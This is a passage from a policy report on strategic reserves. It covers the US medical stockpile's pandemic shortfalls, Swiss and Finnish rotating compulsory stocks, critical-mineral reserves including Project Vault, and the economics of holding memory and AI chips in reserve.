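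The main reason was a purchasing rule that seemed sensible at the time. The stockpile's budget had barely grown since 2002, so it gave priority to products that the market did not sell. Its expert advisers recommended against buying masks, which hospitals could normally order within days. But hospitals and manufacturers kept as little inventory as they could, states had no stockpiles of their own, and much of the production was abroad. In the pandemic, all of these buyers turned to the same market at once.

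The law requires a yearly review of the stockpile's contents, but the last one before the pandemic covered 2016. The expert group responsible for the reviews did not meet from 2018 to 2020, while ASPR was reorganising.

The shortage of masks did more harm than their age. Manufacturers commonly give N95 masks a shelf life of five years, after which the masks lose their official approval. But government researchers tested 3,971 stockpiled respirators made between 2003 and 2013 and found that 98 percent still met the standards for filtration and breathing resistance, according to AIHA (2020), an association of workplace health specialists. A mask must also seal against the face, which those two measurements do not cover.

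Ventilators have to be serviced once or twice a year. The contract for this work lapsed in the summer of 2019, and a dispute delayed the next company, so 2,109 machines were unavailable when the pandemic began, according to The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020). HHS replied that 16,600 others were working and the rest were in normal maintenance, KVIA reported. The two accounts agree closely on how many machines were out of use but differ on whether the delay was routine, and the lapsed contract suggests that it was not.

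Between March and May 2020, ASPR signed ten contracts to buy about 198,000 ventilators for nearly $2.9 billion, according to HHS OIG's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*. That is roughly $14,600 each. By February 2022 the stockpile had 158,000 ventilators. ASPR was planning a five-year contract to store, repair and deploy them at an estimated $111 million a year, or about $700 per machine, which is 5 percent of the purchase price.

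### What has changed since

The stockpile had 626 million N95 masks in February 2022, about 50 times as many as before the pandemic, but no good way to rotate them. Officials told GAO that they lacked the legal authority to sell stock and had asked Congress for permission to sell goods and spend the proceeds on replacements. Beginning in January 2022, the government gave the public 400 million N95 masks from the stockpile, which got them used before they expired but raised no money to replace them.

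More recently, ASPR has been moving back towards specialised products. In 2025 it closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment and one for goods that need extreme cold, which freed almost $38 million that year. In *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026), ASPR says it now wants state and local stockpiles to be the first source of commercially available goods. These stockpiles have no dedicated federal funding, and the 2027 budget request would also end a $240 million programme of hospital preparedness grants. Some states will probably build good reserves anyway (ASPR praises North Dakota's), but others may again rely on the market for masks.

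The U.S. government is reviving vendor-managed inventory, this time for the active ingredients of medicines. An earlier attempt to stockpile ingredients was cancelled in 2022. According to ASPR's *Strengthening America’s Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026), President Trump ordered the government to fill a reserve of them in August 2025, and the first arrived at the end of that year. ASPR has asked for $327 million for 2027, partly to have suppliers store, rotate and replenish most of the priority ingredients. The U.S. Code now has a provision on vendor-managed inventory for the stockpile. Most of these ingredients go into common drugs such as painkillers and antibiotics, so suppliers should be able to sell older stock to ordinary customers, which they could not do with smallpox vaccine.

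### Compulsory stocks in Switzerland and Finland

Switzerland built its system around rotation from the start. Companies that import, make or first sell certain essential goods must sign a contract with the federal supply office and hold a set quantity. The goods include sugar, rice, cereals, animal feed, fertiliser, fuels and medicines such as antibiotics. The target for petrol, diesel and heating oil is four and a half months of normal consumption.

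The company owns the goods and can finance them with a bank loan that the federal government guarantees. The guarantee lowers the interest rate, because the bank gets its money back even if the company fails. In return, the government has first claim on the stock if the company goes bankrupt.

Storage and interest still cost money, so each industry runs a guarantee fund. Companies pay the fund a levy on goods they import or first put on the market, and the fund compensates the companies that hold the stocks. It can also cover losses when prices fall. Customers ultimately pay through slightly higher prices, much as drivers do under the oil obligations described earlier.

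A Swiss food importer can keep the sugar it must hold in reserve in the same warehouse as the sugar it sells. It ships the oldest bags first and replaces them with new ones, and its contract requires only that the total not fall below a minimum. In a shortage, the government lets companies let their stocks fall below that minimum, and the goods reach shops and hospitals through the usual channels, so nobody has to find trucks or customers for a separate government stock.

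Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency owns some stocks itself and pays for its work with a levy on energy, which goes into a fund outside the state budget. For medicines, it also relies on manufacturers, importers and hospitals, which must hold three, six or ten months' normal consumption of certain products, depending on the product. The agency compensates companies for part of the cost.

Setting the obligation in months of consumption also helps companies sell their stock before it expires. If a company must hold ten months' worth and always sells its oldest packs first, each pack leaves the warehouse about ten months after it arrived. A medicine with a two-year shelf life then reaches the pharmacy with about 14 months left. When sales fall, the obligation eventually falls too, so the company is not left with stock it cannot sell in time. But normal consumption is a poor guide to what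 an emergency will require, as the mask figures from 2020 show.

The European Commission published an EU-wide stockpiling strategy in July 2025. It covers goods such as food, fuel and medicines, and proposes a network for governments to coordinate their reserves. The strategy is a policy paper, so it does not itself oblige any country or company to hold or rotate stocks.

### When rotation works

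Suppose a company must hold a reserve of 10,000 units with a useful life of four years, and its customers buy 5,000 units a year. If it always sells the oldest units first, each unit is sold after two years, with two years of useful life left, so the company never has to write any off. If the government instead keeps the same 10,000 units in its own warehouse and sells none, it has to discard and replace all of them every four years, an average of 2,500 a year.

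More generally, a unit waits for as many years as the reserve divided by yearly sales. This wait has to be shorter than the useful life, minus whatever remaining life customers insist on. The table shows what happens to the same reserve at different levels of sales, if customers accept units right up to the expiry date:

| Yearly sales | Time in storage | Units written off per year |
|---|---|---|
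| 20,000 | 6 months | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 years | 0 |
| 2,000 | up to 4 years | 500 |
| 0 | 4 years | 2,500 |

If customers want at least a year of remaining life, the company must sell more than 3,300 units a year to avoid all waste. Ordinary demand therefore has to be large compared with the reserve, and a shorter useful life requires more of it. With a reserve of 300 million N95 masks and a five-year shelf life, ordinary buyers would have to take at least 60 million masks a year.

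The demand must also be for the same item that is stockpiled. A company that holds 10,000 ventilators of one model cannot rotate them if hospitals have switched to another. The same would be true of AI chips if buyers had moved to a newer generation.

Even when rotation prevents write-offs, someone has to bear any fall in price during storage. A hospital will usually pay close to full price for an antibiotic with two years of shelf life left, but a buyer would expect a discount on an AI chip that had spent two years in a warehouse. Under the Swiss model, the levy would have to cover that discount as well as storage and interest.

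## Reserves of the minerals, gases and components used in AI hardware

Metals are the easiest AI inputs to store, and several governments already store them. The gallium used in the lasers that link AI chips to other chips would be just as useful after twenty years in a warehouse, while an AI chip loses much of its value in two. Memory, basic chips and transformers are more specialised, and hardly any public reserve contains them.

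### How the inputs compare

In the table, "new supply" means the time it takes to build new production. Finding another seller is usually quicker, if there is one.

| Input | Use in AI hardware | Main suppliers | How long it keeps | How standard it is | New supply | Public or mandated stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers in optical links, power converters | China, nearly all | Decades if sealed | High, sold by purity | Years | Japan |
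| Germanium | Optical fibre, some network chips | China, over half | Decades | High, sold by purity | Years | United States |
| Rare earths | Magnets in disk drives and fans, wafer polishing | China, most refining | Oxides for decades, magnets for years | Oxides high, magnets low | Years | United States, Japan, South Korea, China |
| Helium | Cooling wafers, finding leaks | United States, Qatar | About six weeks as a liquid, decades underground | High | Years | None large since 2024 |
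| Neon and other process gases | Lithography lasers, etching, coating | Varies by gas | Neon for years, reactive gases for less | High, sold by purity | One to several years | None known |
| High-bandwidth memory | Working memory of accelerators | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years, but soon outdated | Low in practice | Several years | None known |
| Ordinary memory | Servers, computers, phones | The same three | Years, outdated more slowly | High within a generation | Several years | None known |
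| Basic chips | Power supply, timing and control on circuit boards | Many firms, with a growing share in China | Years in dry storage | Low | Years | None known |
| Large power transformers | Connecting data centres to the grid | South Korea, Europe, Japan, Mexico | Decades with upkeep | Very low | Two to four years per order | No US federal reserve |

Alumina refineries and zinc smelters recover gallium and germanium as by-products, so a higher price raises output only if the plants install equipment to extract them. China began to require export licences for both metals in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025. The world produces less than 1,000 tonnes of new gallium a year, and 100 tonnes would take up about 17 cubic metres, so warehouse space is no obstacle to a reserve.

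Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. A shortage of them forced Ford to stop building its Explorer model in 2025, according to *Project Vault*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

A shipping container of liquid helium starts to lose gas after about six weeks, so a chip factory can't stockpile a year's supply as it could with gallium. Helium can be stored for longer underground, and the US government kept it for decades in a rock formation near Amarillo, Texas. The government sold that system to the gas company Messer in 2024, less than two years before Qatar's production stopped, and can no longer decide when to release the helium.

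Transformers can sit in storage for decades, but a large spare often fits only one site because manufacturers build each unit for a particular location and particular voltages. Some also weigh several hundred tonnes, which makes them hard to move. Congress asked for a plan for a national transformer reserve in 2015, and two years later the Department of Energy recommended leaving the reserve to industry. Many American utilities have since relied on a scheme that requires members to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack, once the president has declared an emergency. The scheme does not help data centre developers whose transformer orders are late.

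### The memory shortage

Memory would have been one of the most valuable inputs to hold in reserve in 2026. CNAS reports that some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025. Flash memory prices, which matter for servers' long-term storage, rose by more than 300 percent. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. Even Meta, one of the largest buyers, decided to keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get new servers fast enough.

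High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made the shortage worse for buyers of other memory, because a gigabyte of it takes up three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. If a factory that makes 100 units of ordinary memory switches a quarter of its wafers to HBM, it loses 25 units of ordinary memory and gains only six to eight units of HBM. AI already accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, and each generation of accelerators contains more HBM than the last.

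Memory makers have been slow to increase supply because of past losses. More than 20 companies made memory on a significant scale in the 1990s, and repeated gluts have reduced them to three main producers. These three were losing money again when they cut their investment in 2023 and 2024. The head of SK hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

A government that had bought memory in 2023 would have paid very little and supported the factories through the slump. Ordinary memory would have been a better purchase than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because modules from different makers are interchangeable within a generation and servers use each generation for years. Newer accelerators use later generations of HBM, and manufacturers qualify each HBM product for a particular chip. HBM also has to go inside the accelerator's package, so nobody can add it later.

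If the government bought now, it would pay close to the highest price on record and, as with accelerators, would take the modules from other buyers. Much of the output is also under long-term contract, so it may not be for sale at any price.

### A reserve of standard basic chips

An accelerator needs many cheaper chips around it, such as voltage regulators, clock chips and microcontrollers, which are small processors for simple control tasks. These chips improve slowly, so they suit storage better than HBM. A shortage of them can still be very costly. CNAS cites an estimate that carmakers lost $210 billion in 2021, when they could not finish vehicles because they lacked chips worth a few dollars.

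Newkirk (2025), in *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, proposes a strategic microelectronics reserve that would start with these chips. In this memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, he describes their production as concentrated in a few companies in China. That overstates China's present share, since companies such as Texas Instruments and Infineon make large numbers of them elsewhere. But the problem he most wants to solve is that many products have only one possible supplier for a given part.

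He calls the cause over-specification. Two microcontrollers may do the same job equally well but have different numbers of pins, or the same pins in a different order. A manufacturer that designed its circuit board around one can't use the other without redesigning the board.

Suppose a government stores a million microcontrollers of 100 incompatible types, 10,000 of each. If a fire stops production of one type and its users need 200,000, the reserve can supply only 10,000, because the other 990,000 chips don't fit their boards. If the reserve held a single type that fitted every board, it could supply all 200,000 and have 800,000 left. Standardisation therefore allows a much smaller reserve to protect the same number of users.

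In the first step of Newkirk's plan, chip users in fields such as computing, cars and telecommunications would form a voluntary group modelled on the Open Compute Project, in which companies share data centre hardware designs. They would work out which features make no real difference to performance and agree on common versions. Members would then promise to use the standard chips in a growing share of their new designs.

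Once the standard existed, Congress would authorise the Department of Commerce to buy a steady amount of the chips each year for at least five years. A company could then build a factory knowing it had at least one customer. Newkirk proposes adding more advanced parts later, such as high-capacity memory, to give the government some computing capability in a disaster or war.

He acknowledges three risks. The supposedly unimportant features may turn out to give companies an advantage, carmakers and server makers may have no chips in common, and subsidised Chinese producers could undercut any new factory. In the last case, he would consider trade restrictions or American subsidies. He expects the first two problems to show up early, before anyone has spent much on production.

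The memory shortage suggests that a standard design also cannot make up for a lack of manufacturing capacity. Ordinary DRAM is already standard, and it still ran short once all the manufacturers were at full capacity. A common design lets buyers switch suppliers after a fire or an embargo, but that doesn't help when every supplier is full. Newkirk's purchasing commitment is meant to add capacity, so it matters as much as the standard. The standard would also not help equipment already in use. AI servers would benefit sooner than cars, because their makers design new boards far more often.

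### The US National Defense Stockpile and reserves in Asia

The National Defense Stockpile dates from 1939. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, runs it to keep shortages from disrupting defence and essential civilian industries. In fiscal 2026 the agency committed $2 billion to new purchases, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. Congress had provided the same amount for the stockpile in a budget law in July 2025. The sum is more than twice what the whole stockpile was worth in 2023, when decades of selling off Cold War stocks had reduced its value to about $900 million.

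The purchases included vanadium pentoxide and high-purity aluminium. Eric Mata, who directs the stockpile, said that most of the contracts were also meant to encourage American production. He considers domestic purchases most useful for materials that have no good substitute and few reliable suppliers. In 2025 the agency's specialists also examined surplus military optics at an air force base in Georgia to see whether they could recover the germanium.

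The law reserves the stockpile for national defence and forbids its use for economic or budgetary purposes. Officials therefore could not release germanium just because fibre makers found it expensive.

Japan keeps its reserve mainly for civilian manufacturers. It began storing rare metals in 1983. A state agency, JOGMEC, now holds them and usually aims to have enough for 60 days' consumption, or up to 180 days for metals at greater risk. Japan has also invested in production abroad. After China cut off rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz lent money to the Australian company Lynas, which refines rare earths in Malaysia.

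South Korea announced in 2023 that it would raise its stocks of critical minerals from an average of 54 days' supply to 100. Its procurement agency also keeps common metals such as copper and aluminium, and regularly sells or lends them to smaller manufacturers. This turns over the stock, much as in Switzerland, though in South Korea the state owns the metal.

China doesn't publish the size of its metal reserves, and it uses them to influence prices. In 2021 it auctioned copper, aluminium and zinc in several rounds to lower costs for its manufacturers. It can also restrict exports of metals whose supply it dominates, including gallium, so it needs a gallium reserve less than its customers do.

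Until 2026, the United States had no reserve for civilian industry comparable to those of Japan and South Korea. Mayer Brown's *Critical Minerals Project Vault and the New US Critical Minerals Playbook* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the three countries may or may not coordinate their buying. If they all stockpile at once, each will raise prices for the others.

### How Project Vault works

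Project Vault, formally the US Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve, is a stock of minerals that manufacturers choose and pay for with the help of a government loan. The board of the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal agency that normally finances American exports, approved a loan of up to $10 billion on February 2, 2026 (EXIM, 2026). Private investors were to add about $2 billion. Bloomberg's *Trump Launches $12 Billion Minerals Stockpile to Counter China* (2026) puts the private investment more exactly at $1.67 billion and the loan term at 15 years.

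A private company, VaultCo, runs the reserve. A manufacturer tells VaultCo which materials it wants, in what grade and quantity, and makes a long-term commitment to them. VaultCo uses the borrowed money to buy the materials through commodity traders and stores them in the United States. The manufacturer pays a fee for the commitment and owes storage costs and interest. CSIS explains that VaultCo adds most of these costs to the manufacturer's account, so the manufacturer pays little in cash until it takes the material.

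In normal times, the manufacturer may take out a set amount each year if it replaces what it takes. In a serious disruption, it can take everything. The contracts define what counts as a disruption, so no minister has to decide on a release.

The manufacturer also commits to a fixed price. Suppose a fibre maker has VaultCo buy $10 million worth of germanium. If an embargo doubles the price, the fibre maker gets metal worth $20 million for $10 million plus its share of the costs. If the price halves, it still owes $10 million for metal worth $5 million. This also protects the lender, because VaultCo loses money from a fall in prices only if the manufacturer cannot pay. EXIM expects a profit for taxpayers, but that depends largely on choosing manufacturers that stay solvent for 15 years.

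This is close to a stock ticket for oil, except that VaultCo buys the material to order. But some of its purchases may add little to the world's stocks. Late in 2025 the trading company Glencore agreed to buy nearly 2,000 tons of cobalt that a trader had kept since 2015, and Reuters' sources expected the metal to go into Project Vault, according to MiningMX's *Glencore buys cobalt hoard for US defence stockpile*. That would give American manufacturers a claim on the cobalt, but would only move it from one store to another.

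Any of the 60 minerals on the US Geological Survey's 2025 list of critical minerals is eligible for the scheme. The list includes gallium, germanium and the rare earths, but not helium. The scheme does not cover memory, basic chips or transformers. Even so, some of the first companies to show interest supply or run data centres, including the fibre maker Corning, the disk drive maker Western Digital, and Google.

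### From the announcement to the first deliveries

For months after the announcement, little was public except the size of the loan. Northey (2026) reported in *Trump's mineral stockpile takes shape* that VaultCo still had no board in late February. EXIM has an observer on the board but no vote, and a spokesman confirmed that the government does not run the company. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that a public loan would let traders "openly collude" in buying and selling minerals. He wanted EXIM to have a vote and VaultCo to disclose more.

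EXIM had named three trading firms at the launch: Hartree Partners, Traxys and Mercuria. EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, is a former Mercuria director. In April he said the scheme would be open to all traders, as Bloomberg's *US Mineral Stockpile to Be Open to All Traders, Ex-Im Bank Says* (2026) reported. VaultCo announced its executive chairman, the former Pentagon official Brett Lambert, on July 9.

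In September Glencore and Mercuria each committed $500 million, according to Woolcott (2026) in *Demand-led Reserves*, but the money may not be their own. 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Lambert, describes the same $1 billion as financing the traders will receive from EXIM. If that is right, it doesn't count towards the private $2 billion.

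Lambert said in that interview, in mid-October, that VaultCo was talking to more than 70 companies. He expected to announce loans of several hundred million dollars, perhaps as much as $1 billion, to a first group of more than a dozen manufacturers, which he would not yet name. VaultCo will keep the quantities secret so that sellers in small markets don't raise their prices. This may save money, but *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (MiningMX, 2026) reports that defence firms still think the purchases could push up prices. Because the quantities are secret, outsiders can't tell how many days of supply the reserve contains.

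The first known delivery arrived the same week. A Mercuria executive said that 12,000 tonnes of copper from the Democratic Republic of Congo had entered the reserve as a trial shipment, according to SMM, a metals data company. American industry uses that much copper in about three days.

EXIM's authority expires on December 31, 2026, and Congress had not renewed it as of December 1, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) explains that during a lapse the bank generally could not approve new transactions but could manage existing ones, so Project Vault would not automatically end. The board has already approved the loan, so VaultCo can probably keep using it, but a larger loan or new terms might have to wait until Congress renews the authority. One bill would extend it by ten years.

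EXIM's loan to VaultCo is a large risk for a bank of its size. If fully drawn, the loan would equal more than a quarter of EXIM's total exposure in fiscal 2025, which was $34.8 billion. The bank must stop approving new financing if its default rate reaches 2 percent, and the rate was already just over 1 percent. If VaultCo fell behind on even a modest part of its debt, American exporters could lose access to loans unrelated to minerals.

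### Three aims for one stockpile

Jovanovic has said that Project Vault is meant to be more than a stockpile. *Project Vault*, an analysis from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, argues that his statements contain three conflicting aims: to protect manufacturers in an emergency, to create a market for minerals outside China, and to combine many companies' orders so that banks will finance new mines and refineries.

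VaultCo's goals can conflict, as they do for gallium. Buying quickly, so that a stock is ready for an emergency, means buying from China, while building a market elsewhere means waiting for new plants, such as those planned in Louisiana and Australia, and paying them more. Combining customers' orders works best if they all want the same grade, but many manufacturers have their own specifications.

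Supporters reply that the aims can be pursued one after the other. VaultCo would first buy material wherever it could find it, including China, according to *US critical mineral inventory plan includes buying China metals* (Deaux and Attwood, 2026). Later, it would buy first from American producers, even at a higher price, then from allied countries, and from others only as a last resort. CSIS defends the early Chinese purchases as a buffer while allied countries develop their own supply.

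This order makes sense for an emergency stock, but it helps new producers much less. The first filling is by far the largest purchase, and much of it would go to existing suppliers. Afterwards VaultCo mainly replaces what its customers have taken out. If they take a tenth of the stock each year, a new gallium plant can compete each year for only a tenth of the original purchase. The plant would need other customers or a separate government contract to cover its costs.

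The Columbia analysis also questions the choice of minerals. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that a 60-day supply of copper would cost $4.9 billion, or about 40 percent of Project Vault's money. Copper has a large world market that China does not control, so the same money would do more if spent on a metal such as gallium. The first delivery was nonetheless copper. It was a trial shipment and doesn't prove that copper will dominate, but manufacturers choose the materials and are not required to choose those that matter most to the country.

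Traders are another concern, because they profit from the price swings that the reserve is supposed to soften. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations told Northey that participating companies have good reason to watch what the traders earn. But VaultCo plans to assign each metal to a specialist trader without open bidding, so even a company with a large purchasing department, such as Boeing, may have few other offers to compare.

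The fees may also exclude smaller suppliers, which often have less stock of their own and are more likely to run out. Supporters have no good answer to this yet. If VaultCo ever publishes the names of the first dozen manufacturers, the list would show how serious the problem is.

### When the processing plants are abroad

The most serious objection to any mineral reserve is that ore must be processed before it can be used to make hardware. Foreign plants process more than 70 percent of the world's lithium, 80 percent of its cobalt and up to 90 percent of its rare earths, according to Woolcott. The Columbia analysis points out that a stock of ore is of little use in a dispute with China if only Chinese plants can refine it.

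The same can happen at a much later stage of production. The Dutch company Nexperia makes basic chips on wafers in Europe but has most of them cut and packaged at a plant in China. When China blocked exports from that plant in October 2025, during a dispute over control of the company, Honda had to cut car production within weeks. A reserve of Nexperia's European wafers would not have helped Honda without another plant to finish them.

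Project Vault's managers reply that the reserve will contain a good deal of processed material. Lambert said manufacturers had asked for particular alloys, powders and magnets, and that the detail of their requests surprised him. A company can use a finished magnet at once, wherever its ore came from.

The other is that the reserve can send raw material to a refinery and get it back in a usable form, as Jovanovic explained in Reuters' *US Project Vault aims to close first funding tranche soon, official says* (2026). He hopes such orders will encourage companies to build refineries. The arrangement works if the United States or a friendly country has a suitable plant and VaultCo sends the material before the emergency, because it is too late to start building a plant once exports have stopped.

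Processed material can be hard to resell. A magnet made for one disk drive won't work in another, so VaultCo could not easily sell it to a second customer if the first went bankrupt. Some refined materials also deteriorate. CSIS expects the yearly withdrawals to prevent this, but, as with medical stocks, a company that withdraws a quarter of its stock each year keeps each batch in storage for about four years. That is fine for cobalt metal but too long for some powders and coated parts. The best form to store is usually the most processed one that many buyers can still use. For gallium, that is high-purity metal. For rare earths, it may be separated oxides if the country has magnet factories, and standard magnet alloys or finished magnets if it does not.

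The supply of AI hardware can also be disrupted after the refinery, at the factories that use the refined minerals. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and much of the memory from South Korea. If China stopped selling gallium to the United States and its allies, an American reserve could supply factories in all these places, provided that VaultCo's contracts allowed it. If a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, the gallium could not reach the factories there.

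## What it costs to keep finished AI chips in reserve

At recent prices, storing an AI chip would cost a government between $8,000 and $40,000 a year in interest and lost value, depending on the model and how fast it ages. Warehouse rent adds little. Older chips held their value unusually well during the 2026 shortage, but a government can't count on that when budgeting.

### What a stored chip needs before it can run

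An accelerator can't compute anything by itself. Technicians have to mount it in a server with ordinary processors and memory, connect it to other servers through fast network switches, and attach power and cooling. Then they install the drivers, the scheduling software and the AI models, and test everything for faulty parts. A reserve could avoid some of this work by storing complete racks, but these cost more and take up more space than loose chips.

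The site is harder to provide. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that 100 megawatts is enough for about 48,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 systems. A reserve of 100,000 GPUs would need about 208 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 170,000 American homes. At $10 million per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, the empty data centre would add about $2 billion to the cost.

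The building also has to suit the chips, and a hall that a government prepares for one generation may not be able to run the next. Many Chinese data centres were designed for 7 to 10 kilowatts per cabinet and are moving to 20 kilowatts with liquid cooling, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. A GB300 rack with 72 GPUs needs about 150 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis's figures.

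Tom's Hardware reported that large cloud companies brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous Grace Blackwell systems took. These companies had buildings ready and staff who regularly install such machines. A government with boxed racks and an empty hall would probably need at least two months. Without a hall, it would first have to build one, which often takes more than a year.

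The reserve's owner could instead sell or lend the chips to companies that already have data centres. But *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that few others can use a second-hand H100, because it requires power, cooling, networking and expertise. In a blockade, companies with data centres would have free space mainly where old machines had failed, so they would use most of the chips as replacements.

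### The yearly cost of a stored chip

The holding cost of a chip for one year is:

price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) + storage and upkeep

Suppose a chip costs $40,000, the government borrows at 5 percent, and the chip loses 30 percent of its value in a year. Interest is $2,000 and the loss of value is $12,000, so holding the chip for that year costs $14,000, not counting storage. A reserve of 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion to buy and $1.4 billion to hold for the first year.

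Storage adds little to the cost of keeping a chip in reserve. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the economics of running AI models, assumes that maintaining machines in operation costs 3 percent of their purchase price a year. That would be $1,200 a year for a $40,000 chip, and a chip stored in a box should cost less to maintain.

The interest rate is realistic for the US government. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 4.93 percent in late November 2026, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026). But bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, yielded about 18 percent. If the law made such a company hold the reserve and it borrowed at that rate, the same chip would cost $19,200 a year. A government loan guarantee like the Swiss one would remove much of the difference.

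The yearly cost falls as the chip ages, because the chip has less value left to lose. In the example, the cost drops to $9,800 in the second year and about $4,800 in the fourth. Over four years, interest and lost value cost the government about $35,500, and it still has a chip worth $9,600.

By then the reserve also provides much less protection. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a collection of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a reserve equal to 1 percent of a quarter's sales would equal only 0.16 percent of quarterly sales two years later. Even a large reserve is small compared with current production. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped as much computing power as 2 million H100s, a rate of 100,000 in less than five days.

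### How quickly AI chips lose value

Technical progress gives a first estimate of how much value a stored chip loses each year. CNAS cites an Epoch AI finding that performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. If $40,000 buys 1.3 times as much computing next year, a chip bought for $40,000 this year should then be worth 1/1.3 of its price, a loss of about 23 percent.

Nvidia's figures imply a faster decline. The company introduces a new generation every two years with about five times the throughput for running trained models, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). If the new chip cost the same as the old one, the old one would lose about 55 percent of its value each year. New generations usually cost more, so the real loss should be smaller. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can now generate 30 times as many tokens (small pieces of text)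 per second as its older Hopper chips did a year earlier. But the Blackwell chips were running newer software, and some software improvements also speed up the older chips.

Resale prices show how quickly AI chips lose value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building AI systems from discarded GPUs, compares eBay listings for two Nvidia models with their prices at release. By March 2026 the A100, released in May 2020, had lost 84.2 percent of its value, or about 27 percent a year. The V100, two years older, had lost 99.4 percent, or about 48 percent a year, and sold for $60. The paper also finds that chips lose value faster as they age. If that holds for newer models, a reserve should sell its chips after two or three years.

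Barkr (2026), a company that tracks GPU resale prices, found the opposite trend over a shorter period. Its index, which follows the same models over time, rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, or about 10 percent a year. At that rate, storing chips would have made a profit even after interest. Both findings can be right, because *DumpsterCluster* averages over six to eight years, while Barkr's index covers 20 months that ended in a severe shortage.

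Accountants also disagree about how quickly chips lose value. Many cloud companies write off their chips evenly over six years, which assumes a loss of about 17 percent of the original price each year. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses three years, which doubles the annual loss. Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, partly because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

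In December 2025, Princeton CITP argued that resale prices did not support useful lives of five or six years for AI chips. It expected that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, H100s would become uneconomic to run at any rental price in data centres short of power. Within three months, H100s were almost impossible to rent because customers had taken them all.

### Why old chips became more expensive in 2026

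Most customers rent H100s under contracts instead of buying them. The table shows the typical range for a one-year contract, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

| Period | Price per H100 per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

CNAS wrote in May 2026 that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier. The price was barely higher than in mid-2024 and no higher than in 2023, but a chip of this age would normally rent for far less than when it was new.

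Rents stayed high until the autumn. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that customers were renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original rate (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that rents for every chip model it tracked were 9 to 143 percent higher than a six-year write-off would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nvidia and investors in AI benefit from the belief that Nvidia's chips last, but the independent price data also show a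 strong market.

In normal times, new chips limit the rent on old ones. If a new chip does five times as much work and rents for $5 an hour, nobody should pay more than $1 an hour for the old one. When new chips are sold out, the customer's only alternative to an old chip is no chip, so the rent can rise towards the value of the work. Some customers also prefer H100s for training models, where SemiAnalysis says they can still give the best performance for the money.

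High memory prices also helped the owners of old machines. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and some rental companies then delayed or cancelled new installations. As rents rose, old machines stayed useful for longer because they could still cover their running costs.

This can reverse quickly. H100 rents fell from $8 an hour to $2 by October 2024, partly because companies resold capacity they had reserved, according to an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of Featherless AI, which Willison (2024) summarised in *11th October 2024*. Anyone who bought chips at peak prices did badly. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, when new ones cost $25,000 to $40,000.

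Another reversal may have begun in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said that rents on multiyear leases for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Cheah, again a buyer, had just agreed to lease Blackwell chips for up to 20 percent less than October's average. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

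Some of the extra supply came from data centres in Asia, which expected to lose Chinese customers because of new American export rules and began offering the capacity to American ones. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), the hourly price of a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but it had been only $4.55 a year earlier. Hourly B200 prices fell by 8.8 percent in about two weeks and then recovered slightly. It is too early to say that the shortage is over.

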